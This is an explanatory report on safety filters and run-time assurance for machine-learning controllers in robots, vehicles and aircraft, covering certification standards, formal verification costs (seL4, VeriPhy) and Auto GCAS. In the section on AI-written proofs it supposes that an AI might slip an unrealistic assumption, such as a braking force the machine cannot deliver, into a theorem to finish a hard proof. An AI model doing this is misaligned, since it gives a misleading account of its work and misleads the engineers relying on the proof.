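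Warehouse robots have the same problem on a smaller scale. Negri lists a robot that cannot move, or that is in a restricted zone, as a hazard that could lead to injury. For example, a robot could be stranded in front of an emergency exit. Restarting can also be dangerous. One of the unsafe commands makes the robot resume moving while a person is still 0.8 m away.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest flying in a circle known to be clear as a fallback for fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in flight, and a safe orbit as a fallback for spacecraft. A safe set is defined as one the system can stay in forever, but an aircraft can circle only while it has fuel, so its fallback has to end in a landing. The designer must also make sure the circle stays clear of other traffic. The hazard analysis therefore has to cover the new hazards that the fallback creates.

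### Why a wider domain reopens the proof

Companies usually extend a successful machine beyond the conditions of its first deployment, adding sites, seasons, loads and vehicles. These changes can alter the machine's dynamics, the disturbance bound or the set of harmful states, and then the proof no longer applies as it stands.

In Amazon's fleet scenario, the longer delay makes a stopping margin calculated for 22 milliseconds too small, even though the robot itself does not change, so engineers have to recalculate the safe set. They also have to repeat the hazard analysis, because more robots mean more blind spots.

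Dividing the domain into regions limits rework but creates many cases. Five road surfaces, four ranges of slope, three load classes and four levels of visibility make 240 combinations, not counting the transitions between them. Koopman and colleagues recommend defining detailed regions only for common conditions and covering the rest with one cautious region, for example with a speed limit of 20 km/h. A company can then start with a slow vehicle and prove that faster operation is safe one region at a time. This is probably the most realistic route to a wide domain, although customers have to accept a vehicle that often drives slowly.

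### When to use a filter

Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance if a simple controller meets the requirements, if ordinary simulation and testing give enough confidence, or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. In a system that is neither safety-critical nor mission-critical, it may be a needless complication. It adds cost, parts that can fail, openings for cyberattacks and evidence for the certifier to examine. They think it may suit a critical function that only a complex controller can perform and that conventional methods cannot certify.

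A narrow, well-specified domain makes a safety filter easier to verify, but a simple controller is also more likely to be good enough there. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that engineers mostly turn to machine learning when they cannot specify the operating domain well. The best candidates for filters are probably machines whose task is hard to program but whose dangerous behaviour is easy to describe, such as a robot that handles varied objects inside a fenced cell.

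Defenders of filters can reply that every controller depends on assumptions about its surroundings, and that a filter's designers at least state theirs. Hess and colleagues argue that an explicit safe set makes the assumptions understandable and the safety argument traceable. The braking filter's design specifies the deceleration it relies on, but nobody can find such a figure by inspecting a neural network's weights. The history of RSS supports this reply, because Koopman and colleagues could find the missing collisions thanks to the formula and its assumptions being public.

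The advantage covers only the conditions that someone thought to include in the operational design domain. For example, an auditor could confirm that the light in Amazon's warehouse is between 1,000 and 10,000 lux without checking its colour.

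## What certification standards require of a filter

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. A safety filter fits this definition, so a company that sells a machine with one has to take the filter through the same process as an emergency stop. Standards are mostly voluntary, but laws and regulators rely on them. In the European Union, a machine built to a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Aviation authorities recognise certain standards as acceptable means of compliance.

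Hess and colleagues connect filters to these standards in two ways. First, a filter contributes to the required risk reduction by keeping critical events controllable. Second, newer documents on AI recommend monitoring a data-driven function and moving the machine to a safe condition when the function operates outside the conditions assumed during development. A filter does this for the machine's state and commands, but not for the controller's inputs. If the lighting in a warehouse changes and the controller gets worse, the filter reacts only once a command would take the machine out of the safe set.

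An automated truck that carries pallets through a warehouse can serve as an example for each step of certification. A learned controller chooses the truck's speed, and a filter with a proved safe set applies the brakes for obstacles.

### Hazard analysis and the integrity level

The developer first identifies the hazards, which the proof takes as given, and considers other ways of reducing the risk. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report on AI in safety-related systems, gives the usual order of preference as inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users (identical Indian edition: Bureau of Indian Standards, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024). A filter is a protective device, so an assessor can ask why the company did not make the truck slower or keep people out of its aisles.

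Next, the developer assigns one of the four integrity levels in IEC 61508, which run from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that has to act more than once a year, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures to 10⁻⁵ per hour at SIL 1, and the limit falls by a factor of ten at each higher level. For a function that acts less often, it limits the probability of failing when needed to 1 in 10 at SIL 1, falling to 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4.

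Which limit applies to the filter depends on how often the learned controller behaves dangerously. Suppose the company accepts at most one failure to stop for a person in ten million hours. If the controller behaves dangerously once in 100 hours, the filter has to act about 88 times a year and needs SIL 3. If the controller does so only once in ten years, the filter is allowed to fail in one case out of 114, which corresponds to SIL 2. The developer cannot claim a much lower rate than that, because IEC 61508 allows no claim below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years, for a control system outside the safety system. The developer also needs data to support the claimed rate, and retraining the controller may make the old data irrelevant.

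These numerical limits apply to random hardware failures, such as a dead sensor or a faulty memory chip, which the invariance proof does not cover. The proof counts as evidence against systematic failures, which result from design mistakes present in every truck of the same design.

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, the developer assigns each hazard a level from ASIL A to ASIL D based on the severity of the harm, the exposure to the situation and the ability of the people involved to control it. This analysis must ignore the vehicle's safety mechanisms, so a filter cannot lower the hazard's level, however good its proof, and must itself meet that level. The reduction in uncontrollable events that Hess and colleagues describe counts later, when the developer shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. Civil aviation grades functions from level D, where a failure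 would have minor effects, to level A, where it would be catastrophic.

### Independence from the learned controller

A filter is attractive mainly because it allows the learned controller to have a lower integrity level than the hazard would otherwise demand. This works only if the filter keeps functioning when the controller fails. Under IEC 61508, if the developer does not treat the control system as safety-related, it must be separate from and independent of the safety system. ISO 26262 lets the developer split an ASIL D requirement so that the filter carries the full ASIL D and the controller needs only ordinary quality management, provided the two are sufficiently independent.

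For the truck, the developer has to rule out shared causes of failure in the controller and the filter. If both run on one computer, the neural network must not be able to overwrite the filter's memory or use up its processor time. A failing power supply must not disable both. The developer has to produce this evidence in addition to the invariance proof, which assumes that the filter's command always reaches the brakes.

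Shared perception is harder to deal with. If the controller and the filter rely on the same neural network to detect people, neither brakes when the network misses someone. The network is therefore part of the safety function and must meet the filter's integrity level, which the company wanted to avoid. A warehouse truck can use a certified laser scanner instead, but a car that has to recognise pedestrians at a distance has no equally simple substitute.

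TR 5469 classifies AI components by their use and by how well engineers can assure them. At usage level A1, the component makes automated decisions within a safety function, as the shared detector does. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, it is separated from the safety function and cannot affect it. Components in technology class I can meet existing standards. Those in class II need additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for class III in 2024. Deep learning models usually fall into class II or III.

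For a class III controller at level C, the report offers no recognised way to reduce the risk sufficiently, whereas at level D the concepts of the existing standards apply whatever the class, and the controller may even keep learning in service. An assessor could defend either classification, because the report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a learned controller does this if it keeps driving towards the boundary. The company can probably best argue for level D by designing the filter for constant use, so that its integrity does not depend on how the controller behaves.

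IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for chemical plants and refineries, distinguishes the control system that runs the plant from the safety system that shuts it down. The two normally have separate sensors and valves. A filter that corrects the commands of a learned reactor controller, using the controller's sensors and valves, belongs to the control system. Unless the company builds the control system to the safety standard, it can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from that system, even if the filter is formally verified. A separate shutdown system has to provide the remaining risk reduction. The filter may still be worth having, because it can keep the temperature below the shutdown limit and prevent costly stoppages.

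### Verifying the code and the tools

The developer then shows that the program implements the design. The standards differ in how much a formal proof helps.

| | IEC 61508 (general) | ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | DO-178C with DO-333 (aircraft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels, lowest to highest | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | ASIL A to ASIL D | D to A |
| Formal proof of software | Recommended at SIL 2 and 3, highly recommended at SIL 4 | Recommended at ASIL C and D | Optional, but can replace some reviews and tests |
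| Tests on the real hardware | Still necessary | Still necessary | Still necessary |

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives at level A. Its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, allows a developer to meet some of the objectives by proof instead of by review or test. The method must be sound, the formal statements must match the requirements, and the developer must justify every assumption. DO-333 is the clearest case of a standard that lets proof replace other evidence. Under IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, a proof of the code mostly supplements testing.

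The developer also has to show that the program always finishes in time. This is easy for a switching filter, which performs the same short calculation at every step. If a predictive filter has a stored fallback plan and a checker for new plans, the developer can argue that the solver does not need the high integrity level, although the fallback plan, the checker and the timer do. Otherwise the solver needs a proven limit on its running time.

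In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues examined 16 objectives of DO-178C for a safety monitor. The monitor checks the positions that other aircraft broadcast against a second sensor, so that a collision-avoidance system does not act on false data. The team wrote the monitor's requirements in RTLola, a formal language for monitors, and compiled them into program code. For six of the objectives, including the one that the code complies with its detailed requirements, they argue that automatic compilation ensures compliance. But nobody has qualified the compiler in this approach, so the team claims no special credit and relies on ordinary reviews and tests.

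The paper's examples show why reviews are still necessary, since a formal language can ensure that a requirement has only one meaning but not that the meaning is right. One requirement limits the bearing error to 0.8 degrees at ranges beyond 14 nautical miles, but the formal version, as printed, raises the alarm when the error is within that limit. The specification also contains the formula arctan(370.4/(r − 370.4)), where r is the range in metres, but the printed code computes 370.4/r − arctan(370.4). At one nautical mile, the formula gives 14 degrees and the code gives −78 degrees. Both errors are probably slips made in preparing the paper, not faults in the compiler.

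If the company qualified the compiler, it could rely on the output with less checking. Under DO-330, the companion standard on software tools, a code generator for level A software needs the strictest of five qualification levels, because the tool could introduce an error into the aircraft's software. A theorem prover only checks the software, so the least strict level is normally enough. If the developer wants the proof to replace other verification work on level A or B software, the prover needs the next stricter level, which requires more evidence about the tool.

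### Validating the model

The developer has to validate the proof's model of the truck with measurements, such as the braking distance with a full pallet on a wet floor, because a proof cannot show that its own model is accurate. DO-333 requires the developer to justify the proof's assumptions, IEC 61508 requires validation of the complete safety system, and ISO 26262 requires validation in the vehicle.

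With the proof, testers can concentrate on measuring the properties that the theorem assumes instead of testing every behaviour of the learned controller. This would save more work if one theorem could cover a whole class of similar scenarios, which Hess and colleagues describe as a requirement that researchers still have to substantiate.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera that cannot see a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448 requires the developer to make the known dangerous scenarios acceptably safe and show that the unknown ones are rare enough. A filter can cover many known scenarios with one safe set. It provides little evidence about unknown scenarios, because its designers did not model them, so the developer still needs test driving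 and monitoring in service.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI in vehicles. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) includes a chapter on applying ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems. According to Hess and colleagues, the document requires supervisory and limiting logic that keeps AI-based behaviour within set limits, possibly with a backup that uses no AI. A filter fits this description well, but a simple speed limiter without an invariance proof might fit it too. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. Its structure may soon change, because a list from ISO (2026) shows that in February 2026 the committee proposed a new version in several parts.

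### Changing the controller after approval

A filter should save the most work when the controller is retrained, because the filter's existing proof still counts. ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is partly meant to let companies upgrade the unassured function after initial certification with few changes to the approval.

The developer still has to analyse the effects of each change. A new network may use more processor time or trigger the filter more often, which could raise the integrity level the filter needs. If the truck itself changes, the developer has to revisit both the proof and the measurements. The developer also has to control the software tools, and Torens and colleagues recommend fixing the version of the monitor compiler at the start of development and archiving its source code, documentation and binary.

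TR 5469 warns that continuous learning in service undermines verification, because the function's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. An independent filter can limit the effect of this change on safety, but engineers still have to check whether the machine does its job.

### New European rules for machinery

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a briefing from the Northern Ireland Assembly. Under the regulation, manufacturers of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning must involve an independent body in certifying them. This favours filters, because a learned controller elsewhere in the truck does not by itself trigger the requirement if fixed, conventional software performs the safety function. A learned people detector that feeds the filter could trigger it, although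 the wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers networks that stop learning before sale.

The regulation also requires a self-evolving control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and a filter is a natural way to enforce that limit. Under its rules on changes, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, but a change the manufacturer planned does not count as substantial. A manufacturer that documents in advance that it will retrain the controller behind an unchanged filter therefore has a good argument that retraining is not a substantial modification.

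In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act together with the machinery and civil aviation regulations. The Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). The European Commission has until August 2028 to add detailed AI requirements to it (Ståhl and Romani, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, 2026). Until specific standards exist, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). They also have to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take the state of science and technology into account.

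Ståhl and Romani object that this delay leaves workers without clear protection. They imagine a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of the cause. A formally verified filter would not prevent this accident if it relied on the same detector. But it could record the obstacles in its input and the commands it gave, so investigators could tell a missed detection from a braking failure.

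The international standards for machinery are also incomplete. TR 5469 contains guidance but no binding requirements, as the testing company Nemko points out. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. DIN's project description, *Artificial intelligence*, explicitly includes in the scope non-AI safety functions that keep an AI system safe, which describes a conventional filter around a learned controller. Developers will have to use TS 22440 together with the existing functional safety standards, so it will not replace the steps above. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

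### Aircraft standards and the regulators

Of the standards discussed here, ASTM F3269-21 fits the filter architecture most directly. ASTM calls the unassured part, such as a learned autopilot, the complex function. Four assured components surround it. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor looks for dangerous behaviour, a recovery function keeps the aircraft in a safe state or returns it to one, and a switch selects which function's commands to use. The designer sets bounds for safe operation and an earlier threshold at which the monitor intervenes. ASTM counts any violation of the bounds as a failure of the run-time assurance system, so the company cannot blame it on the learned autopilot.

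*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes how the working group developed this edition. The group's chair and a software specialist from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, helped write the paper. It explains that the complex function may operate only where a suitable monitor and a suitable recovery function are both available. For example, if the monitor works between 60 and 150 knots but the recovery function works only up to 120 knots, the learned autopilot must stay between 60 and 120 knots.

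The ASTM standard leaves the assurance level of the components to a separate safety assessment, for which ASTM refers to the aerospace guidelines ARP4754A and ARP4761. The standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software, and the working group left the implementation of the components to the designer. A company might therefore comply without an invariance proof, by using simulations and flight tests to show that the threshold gives the recovery function enough room.

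The required level varies widely with the operation. Torens and colleagues report that, in Europe, air taxis in the strictest category must keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours, as airliners do. For some medium-risk drone flights, the European regulator EASA has proposed level C for functions whose failure would lead directly to a loss of control. A filter for a delivery drone may therefore need much less evidence than the same filter in an air taxi.

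The industry is writing a separate standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for the learned component itself. A presentation by SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft in December 2026, with a target of 31 December. An analysis of what is missing for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. A company that trains its controller by reinforcement learning will therefore have little specific guidance even after the main standard appears, which makes it more attractive to leave the controller unassured behind a filter.

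In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA distinguished systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue, and favoured gradual adoption. EASA's 2024 guidance covered supervised and unsupervised learning but left reinforcement learning for later. Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reports that in November 2026 the head of the FAA said the agency was exploring the use of AI in its certification work. Using AI as a tool for the regulator does not create a path for approving learned controllers.

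### The dispute over certification credit

Supporters see run-time assurance as the nearest route to certification for learned controllers. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* that such systems do not fit the FAA's existing guidance, partly because nobody can specify their intended behaviour completely. With an assured filter around the controller, the developer can argue that the aircraft is safe without completely specifying the controller. Nagarajan and colleagues add that a company can use commercial components without access to their source code, or automotive parts with a long service record but no aviation paperwork.

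One of the paper's examples is an autopilot that continues to learn in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a recovery function takes over, and the pilot can disconnect both. The example comes from a co-author who is an FAA specialist, which suggests that at least some people at the regulator take the approach seriously. But it is not an official approval, and the pilot is a second backup that an uncrewed aircraft would lack.

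The main objection is that certification work moves from the controller to the filter. Torens and colleagues support run-time assurance but write that most of the burden falls on the monitor and the decision logic. They examined only the monitor and left the decision logic to future work. Nagarajan and colleagues state that if the learned function would need level A, all the components that guard it need level A too. The recovery function also has to work throughout the region in which the learned function operates, and the company has to validate the sensors and the model.

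Supporters can reply that these components are simpler than the controller, which is convincing for the warehouse truck, where the backup only has to brake and a certified scanner can detect obstacles. It is less convincing for an uncrewed passenger aircraft, where the backup may have to navigate, avoid traffic and land. A company that has certified such a backup already has an autopilot that can complete the flight safely, so only better performance can justify the cost of the learned controller.

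Filters also help with some uses of machine learning more than others. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions perception in poor visibility and the prediction of optimal flight paths as problems the industry wants to address. A filter can reject a dangerous flight path but cannot make up for obstacles that the perception system misses, so a safety function that depends on learned perception needs evidence for the perception itself or a second, independent sensor.

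The amount of credit may also depend on how much the developer knows about the controller. Nagarajan and colleagues draw on earlier research to argue that the developer need not treat the complex function as a black box and can claim partial credit for assurance work already done on it. Baheri and colleagues combine run-time guards with extensive testing before deployment. Such testing can show that the controller rarely needs the filter, which can lower the integrity level the filter must meet under IEC 61508.

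## What verified and certified projects have cost

No study has yet measured how much work a proved safety filter saves compared with an established functional-safety process. Hess and colleagues list this comparison as future research and leave open whether an explicit safe set makes specification and verification measurably simpler. A company considering a filter therefore has to estimate the cost from projects that built something else.

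### The seL4 kernel

The best-documented of these projects is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls their access to memory). Its developer, the Trustworthy Systems group, proved that about 8,700 lines of C code meet a formal specification. The group estimates that the whole effort took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. A contributor to the seL4 mailing list recommends using the team's 2014 breakdown of the work instead.

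| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the detailed design meets the specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C code implements the design | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

In total, seL4 cost $362 per line of code. The team estimated that a second kernel of this kind would take 8 person-years, or $127 per line, because the tools now exist. That is about twice what a standard cost model predicts for a kernel without any proof. The blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016) reports that seL4 cost two to three times as much as Pistachio, an unverified research kernel. The post gives the cost of seL4 as under $400 per line without the one-off tools, but the 2014 figure of $362 already includes them.

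Conventional assurance can cost more than formal verification. Trustworthy Systems cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, a security evaluation scheme. At that rate, seL4 would cost $8.7 million. However, this compares a research group's labour with the price of a commercial certification, and the seL4 proof did not by itself earn a certificate.

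Early users and programmers had found 16 defects in the C code before the team began its proof in earnest. The proof exposed another 144 that testing had missed, most of them simple slips such as typing errors or misreadings of the design.

A switching filter might have 1,000 lines of code, which would cost between $127,000 and $1 million at the rates above. But a filter's specification also has to describe brakes, floors and sensors, which engineers can't define as exactly as the memory and programs in seL4's specification. Cost per line is a poor guide to that part of the work. For example, the braking check d ≥ v²/10 fits on one line, but most of the effort goes into showing that the 10 is right for a particular vehicle.

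The timing work on seL4 is more directly relevant, because a filter must also respond within a fixed time. The team redesigned the kernel's scheduler to limit its worst-case delay, and proving the new version correct took nine person-months. The team could then guarantee a response to an interrupt within 481 microseconds, five times the longest delay it measured. If a filter had a similar gap, taking at most 20 milliseconds in tests but guaranteed only to finish within 100, a vehicle moving at 6 m/s would need another 0.48 m of clearance.

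### Certified avionics software

Public cost figures for certified safety software are harder to find. In 2012 NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to show how developers could use DO-333, the formal-methods supplement for airborne software. Cofer and Miller analyzed a flight guidance system with two redundant channels in *Formal methods case studies for DO-333* (2014). They used theorem proving; model checking, which searches all the states of a finite model; and abstract interpretation, which bounds the values a program can produce.

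The 198-page report gives a filter's developer a template for the evidence to submit. It is less useful for budgeting because, according to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* page, the material does not represent a complete certification effort. Also, a flight guidance system is conventional software, so its developer, unlike a filter's developer, does not have to argue that a small verified part can protect a large unverified one.

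Oxford Global Resources, a staffing company, describes a commercial DO-178C project in which an aerospace manufacturer faced a financial penalty because its engineering partner had missed milestones. Oxford supplied seven consultants for 18 months, or 10.5 person-years, in addition to the work already done. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, their time would cost about $2.1 million. This shows that certification work alone can cost millions, but it is a supplier's account of rescuing a troubled project, and nobody can scale the figure to a filter without knowing how much software was involved.

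### From a proved model to a run-time check

A filter's developer also has to connect the proof to a physical machine. ModelPlex and VeriPhy, tools from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their collaborators, automate much of this work. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the process on a small robot that drives towards obstacles.

The model has three main quantities: the distance d to the obstacle, the top speed V and the longest time ε between two control decisions. If d ≥ εV, the controller may choose any speed v from zero to V. Otherwise it must stop. Until the next decision, the distance shrinks at the rate v. Since the robot covers at most εV in that time, it cannot reach the obstacle. The developer proves this in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, which usually completes proofs of such models automatically once the developer supplies the invariants.

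ModelPlex then derives the checks that the filter runs. These compare two successive states and test whether the model allows the step between them (Mitsch and Platzer, *ModelPlex*, 2016). Checking only that d is not negative would be useless, because the check would fail only after the robot had hit the obstacle. To derive the checks, the theorem prover starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the first state to the second. It replaces the instructions in the model with arithmetic, one at a time, until only a formula remains. Each replacement is a proof step, so the formula comes with a proof that it is correct.

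For the robot, the main condition on a proposed speed v⁺ is

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0.

If a command fails this check, the backup controller stops the robot. The robot moves at up to 25 cm/s and can go up to 0.22 seconds between decisions, so the backup takes over once less than 5.5 cm remain.

A second check covers the physics. If the robot measures a distance d⁺ after a time t⁺, it must find that

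0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε and d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺).

The decision must not be overdue, and the remaining distance must be enough to continue at the current speed for the rest of the interval. At 25 cm/s, 3 cm must remain after 0.1 seconds. An obstacle that moves towards the robot can violate this condition, and then the proof no longer applies.

This check detects a deviation only after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer simulated a water tank with a check every two seconds. An unmodelled inflow began at 12 seconds, and the monitor detected it at 14. The inflow was small enough that draining the tank still prevented an overflow. For larger deviations, they add a third check, which predicts whether any disturbance within a stated bound could make the machine unsafe before the next decision. The developer therefore still needs a disturbance bound.

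Checking commands takes much less work than checking the physics. The team tested ModelPlex on earlier models of cars, trains and a ground robot. With an older version of the tool, the command check for a car's cruise control contained 84 operations and needed no manual proof steps, while the check on the complete model contained 1,111 operations and needed at least 52 manual steps. A newer version derived the command checks for four of the models automatically, in less than half a minute each.

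### From the check to machine code

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that a computer cannot run these checks exactly as ModelPlex produces them because they use real numbers, which a processor can only approximate. Mitsch and Platzer left the translation into verified code to future work, and VeriPhy now performs it.

VeriPhy first places the checks in a loop. The program takes a command from the learned controller, checks it, replaces it if necessary and sends the result to the motors. It then reads the sensors and checks that the readings fit the physical model before starting again. KeYmaera X proves that this loop keeps the machine safe whatever command the learned controller outputs.

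The next step replaces each real number with an interval whose ends are 32-bit integers. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. For example, if the distance lies between 5.4 and 5.6 cm, it is unknown whether the distance is at least 5.5 cm. The program treats "unknown" as a failed check and stops the robot. A proof in Isabelle/HOL, another theorem prover, shows that whenever the interval calculation gives a definite answer, the exact calculation gives the same one.

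VeriPhy then implements the loop in CakeML, a language whose compiler has its own correctness proof and produces machine code for common processors. Under the combined theorem, the robot remains in a safe state as long as the program reports no violation of the physical assumptions and does not run out of memory.

The theorem also relies on several things that nobody has proved:

- The drivers for the sensors and motors must behave as specified, and the user has to write them.
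- The learned controller must be unable to overwrite the filter's memory.
- The cores of two theorem provers, about 12,000 lines together, must be sound, as must the solver for real arithmetic.
- A hand-written parser and a manual translation between the provers must be correct.

The sensor assumption is the most demanding, because the proof of the code assumes each reading is exact. The robot's laser sensor could be wrong by up to 3 cm, and it detected obstacles only about 94% of the time. Bohrer and colleagues added a safety margin of about 3 cm for errors in measurement and movement, but this margin does not cover missed obstacles.

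In the hardware test, the robot started 75 cm from an obstacle, and a deliberately faulty controller accelerated it to 25 cm/s toward the obstacle. The filter took over with about 4.6 cm remaining, and the robot stopped 2.6 cm away. Each control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mainly because the distance sensor's driver was slow. With the same delay, a forklift moving at 6 m/s would travel up to 1.3 m between decisions, so the software would need faster sensor drivers before it could run one. The model also assumes that the robot stops instantly, which is reasonable only at very low speed.

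VeriPhy also generated filters for a train and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration, but the hardware test used only the simpler robot. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work made the method more robust and extended it to more kinds of model.

### Which costs recur

Much of the work behind VeriPhy does not have to be repeated for each new filter. The team wrote about 7,000 lines of Isabelle proof on top of an existing 15,000, and these proofs apply to every filter the tool generates. Similarly, the nine person-years the seL4 team spent on tools would not have to be repeated for a second kernel.

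Other work must be redone when the machine changes, and the amount depends on how general the proof is. The robot's theorem holds for any non-negative V and ε, so a faster model of the same robot needs new measurements but no new proof. The table shows what must be redone after several kinds of change.

| Change to the robot | Proof of the model | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained controller | Unchanged | Check the processor load and how often the filter intervenes |
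| Higher top speed | Unchanged, with a new V | Measure the stopping margin |
| Slower computer | Unchanged, with a new ε | Measure the control cycle |
| New distance sensor | Unchanged if the readings have the same meaning | Write the driver and measure errors and missed obstacles |
| Speed too high to ignore braking distance | New model and proof | Measure the brakes and validate the new model |

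Filters with a numerically computed safe set benefit less from this kind of reuse, because a new payload can require a new set. Retuning can also require redoing part of the proof. A new terminal set for a predictive filter needs a new invariance proof, but an engineer can change the rate limit α freely within its permitted range if the theorem covers every value in that range.

The seL4 project shows that the size of a code change is a poor guide to the effort needed to verify it. Small local optimisations took about a day to program and two to three days to verify. A new way of replying to messages affected less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to verify, 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke assumptions that many other proofs used. A safety filter could have the same problem if a second safety limit, such as a maximum tilt, conflicted with the braking that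 the first limit requires.

### A break-even illustration

Whether reusing a filter's proof saves money depends on how many machines share the filter and how often their controllers change.

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A company spends $2 million on the filter's design, proof, software and tools, plus $200,000 on each of ten machine variants, for an initial cost of $4 million. Each time the company updates the learned controller, the filter saves $50,000 of verification work per variant, or $500,000 in total. The filter pays for itself after eight updates.

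| Case | Initial cost | Net saving per update | Updates to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten variants | $4 million | $500,000 | 8 |
| One variant | $2.2 million | $50,000 | 44 |
| Ten variants, with hardware changes that cost $25,000 per variant per update on average | $4 million | $250,000 | 16 |
| Ten variants, with hardware changes that cost $50,000 per variant per update on average | $4 million | None | Never |

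At two updates a year, the first case breaks even after four years and the second after 22. In the last case, if the company replaces a sensor or gripper on every variant after every fourth update, recertifying the filter at $200,000 per variant would use up everything it saved on the controller. These results also depend on the assessor accepting the proof in place of $50,000 of other evidence. If the assessor asks for the old tests as well, the saving disappears, although the filter may still make the machine safer.

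### What AI-written proofs would change

The seL4 and VeriPhy figures date from when specialists guided most of the proof work by hand. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs of research-level theorems, so the same proofs would probably cost much less in 2026. Proof suits automation because a small, trusted program checks the result and rejects any proof with a mistake in its reasoning, so nobody has to trust the AI.

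A second kernel like seL4 would take an estimated 8 person-years, about 6 of them for specifications and proofs. If AI did all the proving, the project would take 2 to 3 person-years, not much more than writing the kernel without a proof. AI could also repair proofs after a design change, which would reduce the recurring work.

The saving is smaller for a filter because much of the remaining work is physical. Suppose proofs make up half of the $2 million initial cost in the illustration and a quarter of the $200,000 for each variant. If the proofs became free, the total initial cost for ten variants would fall from $4 million to $2.5 million, and the company would break even after five updates instead of eight. But AI can also make it cheaper to test the controller directly. If that reduced the filter's saving from $50,000 to $30,000 per variant per update, the company would not break even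 until the ninth update.

The checker also does not check whether a theorem is the right one. It would accept a proof that the robot never hits anything which assumes V = 0, and so covers only a parked robot. To finish a difficult proof, an AI might add a less obvious assumption with a similar effect, such as a braking force that the machine cannot deliver. An engineer who knows the machine therefore has to read the theorem's assumptions, even if nobody reads the proof. The reversed bearing limit that Torens and colleagues published is a mistake of this kind.

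Cheaper proofs could still improve filters, because developers could afford to verify more detailed models. A developer could replace one cautious braking limit with a model that accounts for load, temperature and slope, which would let the vehicle drive closer to obstacles. Someone would have to measure how all three affect braking, and the vehicle would need sensors reliable enough to supply those values to the filter.

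## What deployed and trial systems show

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground. US Air Force pilots have flown with it since 2014. Its history shows how a filter got from a laboratory into hundreds of aircraft, and what its users demanded first. Because it guards a human pilot, however, it cannot show whether a filter makes a learned controller acceptable.

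### Auto GCAS and the 2016 rescue

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor could not tell whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, they found out only after the flight, from the recording of the cockpit display.

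A backup controller defines the safe set in Auto GCAS, so nobody had to compute it in advance. The backup is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. The system predicts where this manoeuvre would take the aircraft and compares the path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffer, the system starts the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

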